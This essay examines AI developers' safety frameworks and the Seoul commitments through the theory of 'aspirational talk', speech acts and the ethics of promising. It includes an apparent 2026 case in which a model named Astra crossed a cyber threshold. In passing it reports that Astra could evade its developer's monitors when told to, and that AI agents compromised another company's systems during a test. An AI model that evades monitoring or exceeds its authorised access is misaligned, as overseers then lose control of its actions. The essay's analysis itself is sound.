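# Aspirational talk as a defense of AI safety commitments that firms may not meet

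## Safety frameworks and the gap between words and practice

A safety framework is a document in which an AI developer says how it will test its most capable models for severe risks and what it will do about those risks. Examples include Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. Most frameworks cover the risk that a model could help someone build a biological weapon or mount a cyberattack, and many also cover AI that speeds up AI research itself. Developers began to publish these documents in 2023, before any law required it, and their practice has sometimes fallen short of the text. By then, business scholars had spent years debating whether companies in other industries that publicly committed to more than they were doing went on to improve their conduct because of the commitment, or mainly made themselves look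 better than they were.

Most frameworks rely on capability thresholds, which are levels of model ability that call for stronger protections. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) finds them in nine of the twelve frameworks that companies had published by December 2025. It was published by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. To apply a threshold, the developer names an ability it considers dangerous, tests its new models for it, and adds protections if a model has it. The protections usually include tighter security around the model's weights (the numbers that training produces, which a thief would need to run the model) and limits on what users can get the model to do. Eight of the twelve companies also wrote down conditions under which they would halt a model's development.

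### How it works: OpenAI's Astra

OpenAI's framework has two capability thresholds, High and Critical. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* defines High capability as one that could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and Critical capability as one that could open new routes. In cybersecurity, a model reaches Critical if it can find previously unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems and write working attacks on them with no human help. It also reaches Critical if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal.

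In the summer of 2026 OpenAI tested a model named Astra against that wording and reported the results in *Path to Astra* (2026). Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench, which measures how well a model turns known vulnerabilities into working attacks. Some of those vulnerabilities might have been in Astra's training data, so OpenAI also tested it on 20 more recent ones, all serious flaws in V8, the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine. Astra did far better on these than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and found and used two previously unknown flaws in the process. Human experts then directed it at a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. It built one attack that broke out of the browser's protective sandbox when the browser opened an HTML file, and another that gave an ordinary user account full control of the machine. OpenAI concluded that Astra was its first model to cross the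 Critical threshold.

Under the framework, that meant stronger protections during development and before release. OpenAI trained Astra to refuse harmful requests more reliably, added monitors that can stop the model's unauthorized actions, and limited the most advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers. It delayed parts of the development and release over several weeks while it did this. On jailbreak tests, in which someone tries to trick the model into giving forbidden help, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI released the model on September 3, 2026. In its *Safety overview* (2026), published the same day, OpenAI admitted that Astra could sometimes evade the company's monitors when testers told it to try.

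This is roughly what a safety framework is for, but OpenAI assessed its own work at every step. It wrote the threshold, chose the tests and judged that its protections "sufficiently minimize" the risk, a phrase with no number attached. It also decided whether a refusal rate of 91.5% was good enough, given the other layers of protection behind it.

### The Seoul commitments

METR introduced the idea of such frameworks in 2023, and Anthropic published the first version of its policy that September. In May 2024, sixteen companies signed the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) at the AI Seoul Summit, which the British and South Korean governments hosted. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit*, they included Amazon, Google and OpenAI from the United States, Mistral AI from France, Samsung from South Korea and Zhipu from China. Each company promised to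 publish a safety framework by the next summit, held in France in February 2025, and not to develop or deploy a model at all if it could not keep the risks below its own thresholds. Four more companies signed later.

*Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, lists twelve of those twenty as having published a framework. Ten of the twelve were among the original sixteen signatories, and the other two, Magic and Nvidia, joined later. Six signatories have published no framework: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. IBM has summarized its existing governance practices and Samsung has written about AI that runs on its devices, but METR counts neither document as a framework.

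Most of the growth came in the year of the deadline. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a review of the science by independent experts, found that the number of companies with frameworks had more than doubled during 2025, to at least twelve. There is little sign of growth since. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which outside experts grade AI companies for the nonprofit, drew on evidence up to June 2026 and still urged Mistral and Zhipu (now Z.ai) to publish a full framework. It made the same recommendation to Alibaba and DeepSeek, which never signed the commitments.

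So eight of the twenty signatories have not published the framework they committed to publish, which anyone can check by looking for it. A gap between a published framework and what the firm does is harder to see, and it has several causes.

### Why text and practice come apart

Laws in California and the European Union now call for safety frameworks, but developers still write the contents. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the twelve frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%; the median was 18%. The details show that the frameworks leave developers a lot of discretion. However, the scores cover only the text, judged against a deliberately demanding standard, and a company may well do more than it writes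 down.

Much of that room comes from the wording. Most of the twelve use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" even for steps as large as a pause in development, so a company that says it may consider a pause and then doesn't pause hasn't broken a commitment. All twelve scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept in terms an outsider could check.

Developers also interpret their own frameworks when a new model is ready. OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision, including whether to accept any remaining risk. At Anthropic, under the version of its policy that Stelling and colleagues scored, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer decided together. A chief executive who makes that judgment is also responsible for revenue and launch dates, and few people can check the result. Seven of the twelve frameworks contain nothing on internal audit. G42,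 a company in the United Arab Emirates, commits to an outside audit every year. Anthropic committed to outside reviews about as often, but only of whether it had followed its procedures, not of whether its protections work. Stelling and colleagues point out that, without independent audits, outsiders cannot distinguish a careful company with a sparse framework from a careless company with a detailed one.

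Companies have also revised their frameworks. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's policy since September 2023, including a 2026 revision that dropped the company's promise to pause unilaterally. Google DeepMind once set a threshold for AI that could substantially speed up AI research, giving the example of doubling the 2020–2024 rate. The next version replaced this with a comparison to "historical rates", without specifying a multiple or years. Outsiders could at least have tried to check whether AI had met the earlier threshold.

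Revising a safety framework can be sensible, since a threshold written in 2023 for models that did not yet exist may have been set in the wrong place. But unless the company explains the change, outsiders can't easily tell whether it has learned something or is backing out of a commitment. Anthropic explained its 2026 revision at length, whereas Stelling and colleagues found no clear justification for Google DeepMind's changes.

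Developers have also committed to protections that nobody yet knows how to build, and this part of the gap has little to do with discretion. The clearest case is loss of control, the risk that a model acts against its developer's wishes and the developer cannot stop it. The median score for protections against it was 6%. Anthropic committed to making "an affirmative case" that such a model is safe but gave no road map for getting there, and Google DeepMind wrote that it was "actively researching approaches". According to the commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI's 2025 framework did not yet specify the responses to Critical thresholds. Astra crossed one of those thresholds less than a year and a half later. Even an entirely sincere developer will have this kind of gap, because it has in effect promised a research result.

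### Three terms from the study of companies

The debate about such gaps developed around corporate social responsibility (CSR). The term covers a company's social, environmental and ethical commitments, such as a clothing brand's code of conduct for its suppliers or an airline's target for cutting emissions. In 2013, Lars Thøger Christensen, Mette Morsing and Ole Thyssen set out their theory of "aspirational talk" in this field.

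Legitimacy is the general belief that an organization acts properly. People are more willing to work for, buy from and invest in a legitimate organization, and officials see less reason to inspect it. A company therefore has a motive to look proper whether or not it changes its behavior.

Decoupling is a lasting separation between an organization's formal policy and its daily practice. A factory has decoupled its safety policy if the manual sits on a shelf for years while the people on the floor work as they always did. A factory that adopted the manual last month and is still training its staff also has a gap, but not a lasting one. An inspector who visits each factory for a day may not be able to tell them apart.

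### What a gap might do

On one view, the gap between words and practice can improve practice. Once a company has described itself as careful, its engineers can quote the description to their managers, and journalists and investors can ask why its conduct does not match. The description also gives employees a goal before they know how to reach it. If this is right, a framework that a company cannot yet fulfil may do more good than one that only records what the company already does. A supporter could cite the case of Astra. OpenAI had published its Critical threshold before any of its models reached it, and when one did, the company held back the release and strengthened the protections.

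The opposing view is that safety frameworks satisfy the public without changing what companies do. On this view, a company gains legitimacy as soon as it publishes a framework, and the people who were demanding proof or a law relax. More ambitious words make matters worse because they win more approval for the same conduct. The Future of Life Institute leans this way in its summary of the 2026 grades, which describes the frameworks as having "weak teeth" and finds that reassuring public messages from the leaders of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI diverge from how those companies behave. A sceptic could also explain the Astra case differently. OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks after AI agents compromised the systems of another company, Hugging Face, during a cybersecurity test. Fear of a repeat could explain much of the caution that followed, with or without a framework. We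 can't know what OpenAI would have done that summer without one, so the case does not settle much either way.

The disagreement matters in practice to investors, journalists, nonprofits, governments and others outside AI companies who make demands on them. They can ask for modest commitments that a company will keep, or for ambitious ones that it may miss, as the Future of Life Institute did when it asked Anthropic to restore its promise to pause. If ambitious promises improve practice, they are reasonable to request even from a company that might break them. If they mostly win approval, it would be better to insist on something small and checkable, such as an annual audit. The choice matters more in the United States for now. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, reported in September 2026 that the country would stay with self-regulation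 after six developers signed a new set of commitments on audits and internal controls.

How much a modest request can achieve depends on the subject. Stelling and colleagues calculated what a company would score if it copied the best existing provision on every criterion. In risk governance, which includes audits and board oversight, it would score 75%, against a median of 20%, so outsiders could ask for a great deal that some company has already agreed to. In risk analysis, which includes saying how much risk is acceptable and how to measure it, the company would score only 28%, so a modest request would achieve very little, because no developer has yet written down anything much better.

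Ambitious requests also have a drawback, because some companies can agree to them with little effort. For 24 of the 65 criteria, the highest score went to a company outside the five leading developers. One explanation Stelling and colleagues offer is that such companies face less pressure to carry out what they write. Outsiders' reactions to missed commitments also affect what companies write. Companies will learn to write "may" instead of "will" if outsiders punish every missed commitment, but they can use strong wording without consequence if outsiders punish none.

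## What aspirational talk is, and how it differs from a promise

Christensen, Morsing and Thyssen define aspirational talk as "organizational self-descriptions to which current practices cannot yet live up" (*Talk-action Dynamics*, 2021). They coined the term in *CSR as Aspirational Talk* (2013), where they disputed the common view that a company should eliminate every gap between what it says about its responsibilities and what it does.

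A company may acknowledge the gap by writing that it "aims for" something or is "working towards" it. But Christensen and colleagues also count what they call productive idealizations as aspirational talk, in which a company describes itself as if there were no gap. Penttilä's *Aspirational Talk in Strategy Texts* uses a wider definition that covers goals and ideals as well as self-descriptions. Safety frameworks consist largely of plans and conditional commitments, so the wider definition fits them better.

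Neither definition depends on motive, so a research team's honest target and a marketing department's boast both count as aspirational talk if practice falls short of them. This suits scholars who study the effects of such talk, but it is less helpful to someone who wants to know whether the company behaved well in saying it.

### Speech acts

The theory builds on the work of the Oxford philosopher J. L. Austin, whose *How to Do Things with Words* came out in 1962. Austin noticed that people often use words to act, not only to describe. A person who says "I apologize" has apologized, and a priest who pronounces a couple married has married them. Austin called such utterances performative.

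Suppose the chief executive of an AI developer announces, "We will not release a model that fails our biosecurity tests." Austin would distinguish three acts. She utters a meaningful sentence (the locutionary act), and in doing so commits her company to something (the illocutionary act). She may also reassure a minister or annoy a competitor, which are perlocutionary acts. The commitment exists as soon as she has spoken in the right circumstances, whereas the reassurance depends on the minister. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Speech Acts* gives a test for telling illocutionary acts from perlocutionary ones. A speaker can urge someone to shut the door by saying "I hereby urge you to shut the door", but nobody can persuade anyone by saying "I hereby persuade you". Similarly, a company can commit itself by making an announcement, but the announcement doesn't make it careful.

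Christensen and colleagues are mainly interested in the perlocutionary side. Austin's favorite examples were ceremonies such as weddings, where everyone knows what should happen next. A corporate aspiration has no such script. It may take years to carry out, and its listeners include employees, activists and regulators who want different things. Christensen and colleagues therefore study uptake, meaning what all these people do in response, over a long period. (Philosophers also use the word more narrowly, for a listener's acceptance of a speech act, as when someone takes a bet.)

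Austin and his student John Searle both recognized a class of speech acts, called commissives, by which speakers commit themselves to a course of action. Christensen and colleagues put CSR talk in this class, with the promise as its strongest member. A commissive differs from a description in what has to change when the words and the world disagree. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives an example adapted from the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe. A man goes round a grocery store with a shopping list from his wife, while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If the husband's list doesn't match the cart, he should change the cart, but if the detective's list doesn't match, the detective should change the list. Assertions and forecasts are like the detective's list, and promises are like the husband's. A productive idealization causes confusion because the company words it as a description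 but hopes that its staff will act to make it true.

Speech acts can also go wrong. A passer-by who announces the name of a new ship has named nothing, because she has no authority to do so. Austin called this a misfire. Someone who promises to come to lunch with no intention of coming has still made a promise, but Austin called this an abuse. To avoid both, the speaker needs an accepted procedure, the right words, a suitable setting, authority and the right intentions. Searle also held that people can promise only future things within their control, and cannot promise what both sides can plainly see is impossible. So an intern who announces a pause in development has misfired, while a chief executive who announces one insincerely has still committed the company. Christensen and colleagues use "misfire" more loosely, for talk that fails to get the response the organization wanted.

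### Why the authors avoid the word "promise"

Christensen and colleagues accept that some corporate statements are promises, such as "We will be CO2 neutral by 2030". Most are less definite. A company that writes "Sustainability remains an integral part of our objective and values" has committed itself to something, but neither its customers nor its managers could say exactly what. BP's slogan "Beyond Petroleum" is even vaguer. Both sides can usually tell later whether a speaker kept a definite promise, but they would first have to argue about what these vaguer statements mean. Christensen and colleagues therefore prefer a weaker term than "promise".

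This is a good reason to find another word for vague statements, but it doesn't justify reclassifying definite ones. The Seoul commitments set a deadline for publishing a framework, so the signatories that never published one broke a promise, even if much of the surrounding text was aspirational. Christensen and colleagues point out that people sometimes treat even a vague statement as a promise and expect the company to act on it.

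Christensen and colleagues also set aside Searle's requirement that the speaker be sincere. Outsiders can rarely tell what a spokesperson believes, and a company's sincerity is even harder to judge, since the researcher who drafted a framework may mean every word while the finance director regards it as decoration. They add that sincerity doesn't determine whether a statement succeeds. An engineer can quote the framework to her manager whether or not the chief executive meant it. In their view, publicity partly replaces the sincerity that friends rely on, because a commitment that a recognized spokesperson makes in public is hard to disown.

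All this is a reasonable way to judge what a company's words bring about, but not whether the company wronged anyone. Intent can also affect what the words bring about, since a company that never meant to keep a commitment will probably put less money behind it.

### Forecasts, vague statements and lies

A developer might say several things about protecting its model's weights from theft. "We will have the new security system running by June" is a promise. "We expect to have it running by June" is a forecast, and if June passes without the system, the developer was mistaken but has not broken its word. "We take security seriously" is vague. "The system is running" is a lie if the speaker knows that it isn't. "We aim to have it running by June" is openly an aspiration.

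A promise, a forecast or a lie can also be aspirational talk. Whether a statement is a promise, a forecast or a lie depends on what the speaker undertakes or believes, whereas Christensen and colleagues identify aspirational talk by comparing an organization's words with what it does. Promises and forecasts are also hard to tell apart when a company forecasts its own conduct, since listeners will reasonably hear a plan. Following Austin, Christensen and colleagues observe that "We shall be sustainable" could be a report, a promise, an expression of intention or a forecast, and that organizations may like to leave open which it is.

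In 1984, the communication scholar Eric Eisenberg coined the term "strategic ambiguity" for the deliberate use of vagueness to accomplish one's goals. As Christensen and colleagues present his argument, vagueness lets people who disagree about the details support the same aim, and it lets a company adjust its plans as it learns. But the company can also deny any interpretation of its words under which it has failed. Christensen and colleagues think that vagueness helps while managers are still working out an aim but gets in the way once the work should start, because people then need to know what to do. They also warn that it thrives in new fields, where the public knows little and a company can get its own meaning of "accountability" or "transparency" accepted as the standard one.

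AI safety is such a field, and most of the published frameworks rely on vague wording. An outsider can show that a company missed a June deadline, but not that it fell short of "robust safeguards". Vague wording doesn't reliably protect a company, however. BP's critics parodied its slogan "Beyond Petroleum" and used it to press the company to give up fossil fuels.

A lie is, roughly, a statement that the speaker believes is false but presents as true. A company might defend a flattering self-description by saying that it hopes to make it true, and the philosophy paper *Conservative speech* describes aspirational speech as aiming to make itself true. But a listener who takes the sentence as a report will act as if it were already true. Fischer and Alvesson (2025), in *A Theory of Leadership Meta-Talk and the Talking-Doing Gap*, argue that what managers say about the purpose and significance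 of their own actions is selective and only loosely connected to what they do, without necessarily being truthful or deceptive. This is plausible for a chief executive's remarks about the company's mission, but it is a poor defense of a statement about how many models the company has tested.

### Four test cases

Suppose a developer announces a safety goal for the end of next year, calls it a goal, and says it will publish a grade on its progress every few months. Anthropic now publishes some of its plans in this form. The goal is aspirational talk, but the commitment to publish grades is a promise. The developer wouldn't break a promise by missing the goal, but it would if it stopped publishing grades after a bad quarter, and it would come close if it quietly made the goal easier. One weakness is that the company may be grading its own work, in which case outsiders have to trust the grades.

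A harder case is a firm that says "we will pause if protections are not ready" but privately expects not to. On Austin's account, this is still a promise, but it is an abuse. It is hard to detect because the firm behaves just like one that means it until a model arrives whose protections aren't ready. But expecting to fail is not quite the same as intending to fail. The firm's leaders may sincerely want to pause but think they will give in when a competitor is about to overtake them, like a smoker who promises to quit and doubts that he will. The smoker is honest about his intention, but he misleads anyone counting on him if he hides his doubt. Since Christensen and colleagues set sincerity aside, their theory cannot distinguish between these firms. An outsider could get some evidence by asking about preparations, such as whether the firm has decided who would call a pause and whether it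 has told its investors that one could happen.

The hardest case for Christensen and colleagues is a firm that says "We test every model before release" but tests only half of them. The claim fits their account of a productive idealization, since it is a self-description that practice doesn't live up to. But it is also a false statement in the present tense about something the firm can count. If the person who approved it knew the figure, it was a lie, and a company that makes such claims to customers may also be breaking the law. If the communications staff believed it, nobody lied, but the firm was careless and can correct the sentence immediately. The words "cannot yet" in the definition hardly apply either, because such a firm could usually test the other half if it chose to spend the time and money. The false wording also works against Christensen and colleagues' purposes, because they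 expect pressure to come from people who notice a gap between talk and practice, and outsiders who believe the claim won't see one.

Finally, a developer may pledge security that no one can yet achieve, such as keeping its weights safe from the most capable state-backed hackers. Whether this is a promise depends partly on who is listening. Security engineers know this level of security is out of reach and will take the pledge as a goal to work toward, but a minister may not know and may take it as an assurance. The developer is aware of this difference, so it is responsible for the minister's mistake if it does nothing to correct it. The developer could also rewrite the pledge as one it can keep, such as "We will not train a model above this threshold until we have that level of security." This requires no scientific breakthrough, since the developer can always comply by not training the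 model, though it might have to stop for years.

### What a company owes to people who relied on its words

In *Timely Hypocrisy?* (2020), Christensen and colleagues acknowledge that companies often write about their aspirations "as if they reflect already existing practices", because they want to improve their reputations and motivate their staff. They expect this to provoke charges of hypocrisy, which they think can be useful because critics may use them to demand better conduct. This argument about later benefits doesn't address the effects on people who believed the wording in the meantime. Because of it, an engineer may have taken a job, a hospital may have bought the model, and an official may have put off drafting a rule.

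What these people can demand depends on why promises bind, and philosophers disagree about that. *Promising* (Scanlon, 1998) describes one approach on which a person who breaks a promise violates the rules of a valuable social practice, and another on which she directly wrongs the person whose expectations she disappoints. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Promises* (2008) also covers a third approach, on which people have the power to bind themselves by declaring that they do. On this third approach, a company can avoid the obligation by writing "we aim" and never using that power, but the wording protects it much less if promises bind because of the expectations they create.

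Scanlon is among those who stress expectations, and his Principle F sets out when they create a duty to perform. It applies when one party deliberately leads another to expect some action, knows that the other wants to be assured of it, means to provide that assurance, and has good reason to think it has succeeded. Both sides must also know all of this. The first party must then do what it led the other to expect, unless it has some special justification or the other releases it. None of these conditions requires the word "promise". A company that signs commitments at a government summit, knowing that officials want assurance, probably meets them, while one with a slogan on its website probably doesn't, because nobody could name the action they were led to expect.

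Safety frameworks fall somewhere between aspirational talk and promises, since developers usually reserve the right to revise them. Under Principle F, only the party that received an assurance can waive it, and the public has no way to consent when a developer changes its framework. A revision clause that was visible from the start answers part of this objection, because readers could expect the company to follow the text only until it announced a change. But few readers would understand such a clause as permission to drop a commitment as soon as it becomes expensive.

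A company that doesn't meet these conditions can still owe something. Pomona College's *Criticism of Hume on Promises* (2023), a set of course notes on Scanlon's book, describes his three other principles about misleading people. Under these, someone who has raised an expectation may warn the other person that it is mistaken or compensate her for what she loses, while only Principle F requires him to do what she was led to expect.

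How much a warning or compensation is worth depends on who receives it. The hospital that bought an untested model needs to be told at once, and money can cover much of its loss. The engineer needed the warning before she turned down another job. Lauriano, Reinecke and Etter (2022), in *When Aspirational Talk Backfires*, studied employees of a cosmetics company that had won awards for sustainability, and found that the company's high aspirations had raised their moral expectations of it. Some judged it hypocritical when its conduct fell short, and employees' judgments varied with whether they focused on results or on principle. The study covered one company in another industry, but staff who join an AI developer because of its safety commitments may well react the same way.

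Of those who rely on a company's commitment, officials are the hardest to compensate. A government that held back a bill because of a voluntary commitment cannot recover the lost time, and the extra risk fell on members of the public who never dealt with the company. The philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson regards a promise as an invitation to rely on the speaker, that is, to plan around what the speaker will do. A company that cites its framework when arguing against a bill extends that invitation to legislators. It therefore owes them early warning of serious doubts about keeping its commitments, as well as of any final decision to break them. By this standard, the firm that privately expects not to pause does wrong by staying silent, well before it has a model that would require a pause.

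It is less clear whether people have a complaint if they lost nothing. Schwimmer argues in *Inspire Responsibly* that aspirational talk becomes irresponsible when the expectations it creates lead to illegitimate harm to employees or other stakeholders. Scanlon would allow a complaint even without such harm. He imagines a man with an embarrassing secret who asks a friend to promise not to tell it. The man would have done nothing differently without the promise, yet the friend would still wrong him by telling, because the man wanted assurance and the friend gave it. Similarly, many citizens can't do much in response to an AI developer's safety commitment, but they would like to be able to believe it.

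Scanlon discusses a profligate friend who has broken so many promises that nobody expects him to keep the next one. If obligations come from expectations, this friend seems to owe nothing, and by the same logic a developer could escape its duties by becoming notorious for breaking its commitments. The idea that promising is a shared practice handles this problem better, because an unreliable developer takes advantage of trust that others have earned and leaves less of it for them. Christensen and colleagues describe a similar danger, "aspirational inflation", in which audiences hear so many ambitious claims that they stop expecting any of them to matter. When one developer abandons a commitment, officials have reason to discount what its competitors say, even when those competitors are sincere.

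### Whether to label a goal as a goal

A company can avoid most of this by saying plainly that a goal is a goal and describing its current practice next to it. The engineer, the hospital and the official then know what the company does now, and it has not invited them to count on the goal being met. The company still has to try to meet the goal, because "we aim to" expresses an intention and a company that isn't trying is being insincere. It also has to call the goal a goal wherever it mentions it. Doing so in a footnote doesn't excuse a company that lets its chief executive tell legislators "this is what we do".

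Honestly labeling a commitment as an aspiration may also remove the pressure to improve. Christensen and colleagues write that aspirational talk plays down the complexity of reaching a goal in order to get people to act on it. A cautious target with its difficulties spelled out is less rousing than a bold description. The label also gives a company an excuse, because critics can't accuse it of breaking a promise if it only set a goal, and it can reply that goals are sometimes missed.

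However, Christensen and colleagues count "We aspire to" as aspirational talk, so their theory doesn't require a company to present its goals as descriptions of current practice. A labelled goal can put more pressure on a company than an idealized self-description, because the company has publicly acknowledged the gap between its goal and its practice. If the goal has a date and a measure, a journalist can find out without a leak that practice falls short, but if it has neither, the label mostly protects the company. They don't directly compare the two kinds of wording, so it's uncertain how much is lost by labelling a goal as a goal.

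Stating an aspiration instead of making a promise probably loses the most when the commitment is to pause. A commitment to pause is meant to bind a company when it would rather go ahead, and a company that has only said it aims to pause can still go ahead. Less is lost with research problems, since no wording can oblige a company to discover something. A developer could therefore describe securing its weights against the world's best hackers as a goal, and still promise to test every model, publish the results and hold back those that fail, all of which it can already do.

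## The argument that ambitious words can raise later practice

The claim in *CSR as Aspirational Talk* is a cautious one: a gap between a company's words and its conduct is not necessarily bad, and it may help to bring about improvement. Christensen and colleagues developed the reasoning behind this over several papers. It comes down to five premises:

1. Organizations partly find out what they want by talking.
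2. A public statement by an authorized speaker creates expectations.
3. A visible gap between the statement and current practice gives critics and employees material for demanding action.
4. Charges of inconsistency are costly to organizations, which sometimes respond by improving their practice.
5. If outsiders insisted that words match present practice, organizations would make fewer ambitious statements.

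The conclusion is that outsiders should tolerate some gaps for a time.

For example, an invented AI developer called Larkfield released eight models last year, and outside experts tested four of them for severe risks before release. In its new safety framework, Larkfield pledges that outside experts will test every model.

### Finding out by talking

Christensen and colleagues take from the organizational theorist Karl Weick the idea that an organization often knows little about a subject before it starts talking about it. Their example is Oticon, a maker of hearing aids, whose employees talked themselves into the company's new structure by answering journalists' repeated questions about it. *Formative Perspectives on the Relation Between CSR Communication and CSR Practices* (Schoeneborn, Morsing and Crane, 2020) describes organizations as perhaps the most dedicated audience for the messages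 they address to others.

When Larkfield's policy team drafts the pledge, it has to decide whether a lightly modified version of an old model counts as a new one, whether the pledge covers models that only staff use, and how many days outside testers will get. The company didn't have to answer these questions when it arranged outside testing only at its convenience.

This is plausible, but it only partly supports the argument. Larkfield could have settled all these questions in an internal memo. It might also discover, while drafting, that it doesn't want to give outside testers access to its most valuable models. The other premises have to justify making such statements in public, and making ones that go beyond a firm's current practice.

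### Raising expectations

Larkfield's chief executive announces the pledge at a product launch. Christensen and colleagues consider a public statement by a recognized spokesperson hard to disown. If an engineer had said the same thing on a podcast, Larkfield could have dropped it the next day.

There is some evidence that ambitious statements raise expectations, as they did among the cosmetics employees Lauriano and colleagues studied. Lisa Koep interviewed CSR professionals in Britain, Ireland and the United States, and according to Emerald Publishing's *Tweet this*, one executive described public statements as a "commitment device". That remark deserves little weight, since people who produce such statements for a living have reason to think they matter.

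A pledge can also create unhelpful expectations. A safety engineer who hears it may expect a larger testing budget and ask for it, but an official may assume that the problem is already being dealt with.

### Giving critics something to use

Suppose Larkfield publishes a report with each model and names any outside testers in it. A journalist goes through the eight reports and finds testers in four. The pledge makes her story much easier to write, because she only has to show that Larkfield said it would use outside testers, without convincing readers that outside testing is worthwhile. Inside the company, the head of safety can quote the pledge in a budget meeting. Christensen and colleagues mention similar "internal activists" at the drug company Novo Nordisk, managers who presented the company's responsibilities in a way that changed how other managers understood them.

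All this depends on people seeing the gap, and Christensen and colleagues acknowledge that outsiders often know only what an organization tells them about itself. If Larkfield leaves testers out of its reports, the journalist has nothing to count, and the employees who know the figure may have signed confidentiality agreements. The premise is therefore stronger for commitments that leave a public trace, such as publishing a document by a certain date, than for the internal testing and security work before a release, which makes up much of what safety frameworks cover.

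### Making inconsistency expensive

Once the journalist's story is out, Larkfield can test the other models, soften the pledge, explain away the shortfall, or wait for people to lose interest. If it cares only about money, it will test the models only when that is the cheapest option.

If outside testing delays each model by three weeks and each week costs $1 million, testing four more models a year costs $12 million. If Larkfield would lose $20 million in contracts by ignoring its critics, testing is cheaper than doing nothing. But Larkfield would instead rewrite the pledge to cover only "our most capable models" if the embarrassment would cost it just $5 million. Critics can change this result by making the rewrite as embarrassing as the original gap between pledge and practice, but only if they notice the rewrite.

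Christensen and colleagues point out that an aspiration isn't a legal contract, so a company that falls short mainly loses reputation and trust. That loss may stay about the same while acting on the aspiration becomes more expensive. When a competitor is about to release a similar model, Larkfield could lose its largest customer by waiting three weeks. This premise therefore works better for cheap commitments, such as publishing test results, than for a pause in development.

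Backing out of a public commitment may get harder over time. Christensen and colleagues borrow the term "moral entrapment" from a study of banks to describe how an organization's public statements give others the means to hold it to them, which makes it harder to withdraw. Each time Larkfield answers a critic by repeating its pledge, it makes a later withdrawal more awkward. Its managers may also come to see themselves as people who run a company that welcomes outside testers, and some of them would then defend the testing even when no journalist was asking about it.

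### Keeping companies from falling silent

Christensen and colleagues argue that if companies avoid stating high ideals because they fear harsh accusations of hypocrisy, critics will have fewer inconsistencies to point out. Under a strict rule of consistency, Larkfield could write "Outside experts test some of our models," which would be true but of no use to the journalist.

Companies do sometimes keep quiet about their conduct. Schoeneborn and colleagues cite research on "greenhushing" by hotels, which deliberately under-reported their environmental work. But the hotels kept quiet about good practice, and they did so to avoid making holidaymakers feel guilty. The research therefore doesn't show that fear of hypocrisy charges keeps companies silent.

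The premise also depends on what kind of consistency outsiders demand. If they only insist that companies describe the present accurately, Larkfield can still write, "Outside experts tested four of our eight models last year and will test all of them by next December." Larkfield would have to give up its pledge only if outsiders objected to any commitment that went beyond current practice. Critics such as the Future of Life Institute do not raise that objection, since they ask AI developers for more ambitious commitments.

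A narrower version of the premise still holds. If Larkfield expects the same scorn for testing seven models out of eight as for testing four, it has a reason to pledge less next time. Outsiders who want ambitious pledges should therefore distinguish a near miss from a pledge the company ignored. Christensen and colleagues add that competitors may copy an ambitious statement until a whole industry expects the practice, and this benefit would also be lost if the first company kept quiet.

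### When a gap deserves patience

The premises support the conclusion that tolerating a gap between talk and practice can improve practice, because organizations "sometimes" respond to pressure by acting. They don't establish that it usually does. Christensen and colleagues therefore attach conditions, and a company that doesn't meet them has a weak case for asking others to tolerate the gap.

One condition is that the company makes public both its aspiration and its reasons for any delay. Larkfield couldn't ask for patience while keeping the number of tested models secret.

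Outsiders also have to apply the right amount of pressure, which Christensen and colleagues call "optimal pressure". Too little gives Larkfield no reason to spend money on the pledge, and too much may discourage it from making another. Christensen and colleagues don't say how to recognize the right amount in advance.

Christensen and colleagues also want the wording to become more precise as the work proceeds. Larkfield might start with "independent scrutiny of our models", but before the first deadline it would need to say which models will be tested, by whom and with how much access.

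Finally, the company and its critics have to be willing to negotiate timetables. Christensen and colleagues imagine outsiders offering to tolerate what looks like hypocrisy if the company documents every step, including those that led nowhere, and lets them take part. Each quarter, Larkfield might publish a count of tested models, the names of testing firms that turned it down, and an account of any release that went ahead untested.

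It is less clear who could strike this bargain with an AI developer. A union can negotiate for its members and a large customer for itself, but a journalist or a nonprofit has no authority to accept two more years of untested models on the public's behalf. Outsiders can still use the bargain to judge whether a company is serious, because even this sympathetic theory doesn't justify patience with a developer that refuses to publish its progress.

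### Four kinds of talk and how each fails

Christensen and colleagues distinguish four "modalities" of aspirational talk: exploration, formulation, implementation and evaluation. People expect different things from each, just as they do from a brainstorming session and a public apology about the same goal. The modalities overlap, and a company often returns to an earlier one, so they are not a fixed sequence of stages in a plan.

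| Modality | Typical example | The talk works if | The talk fails if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploration | Brainstorming session | it leads to new ideas | participants grow impatient or won't join in |
| Formulation | Vision statement | managers with different interests agree on a direction | audiences become cynical or give the words an unwelcome meaning |
| Implementation | Strategic plan | employees and outsiders press for action | nobody pays attention, or people have heard too many such claims |
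| Evaluation | Excuse | the audience accepts the explanation | the audience distrusts the company or is tired of the excuse |

During exploration, Larkfield's employees can suggest giving testers a permanent office in the building without having to find the money for it. This freedom is useful but doesn't last, because an engineer who has been to several such meetings and seen no change will stop contributing. During formulation, senior managers choose wording that both the safety team and the sales team can accept. Readers may then take "our models" to include those Larkfield uses only internally, and demand outside tests of those as well.

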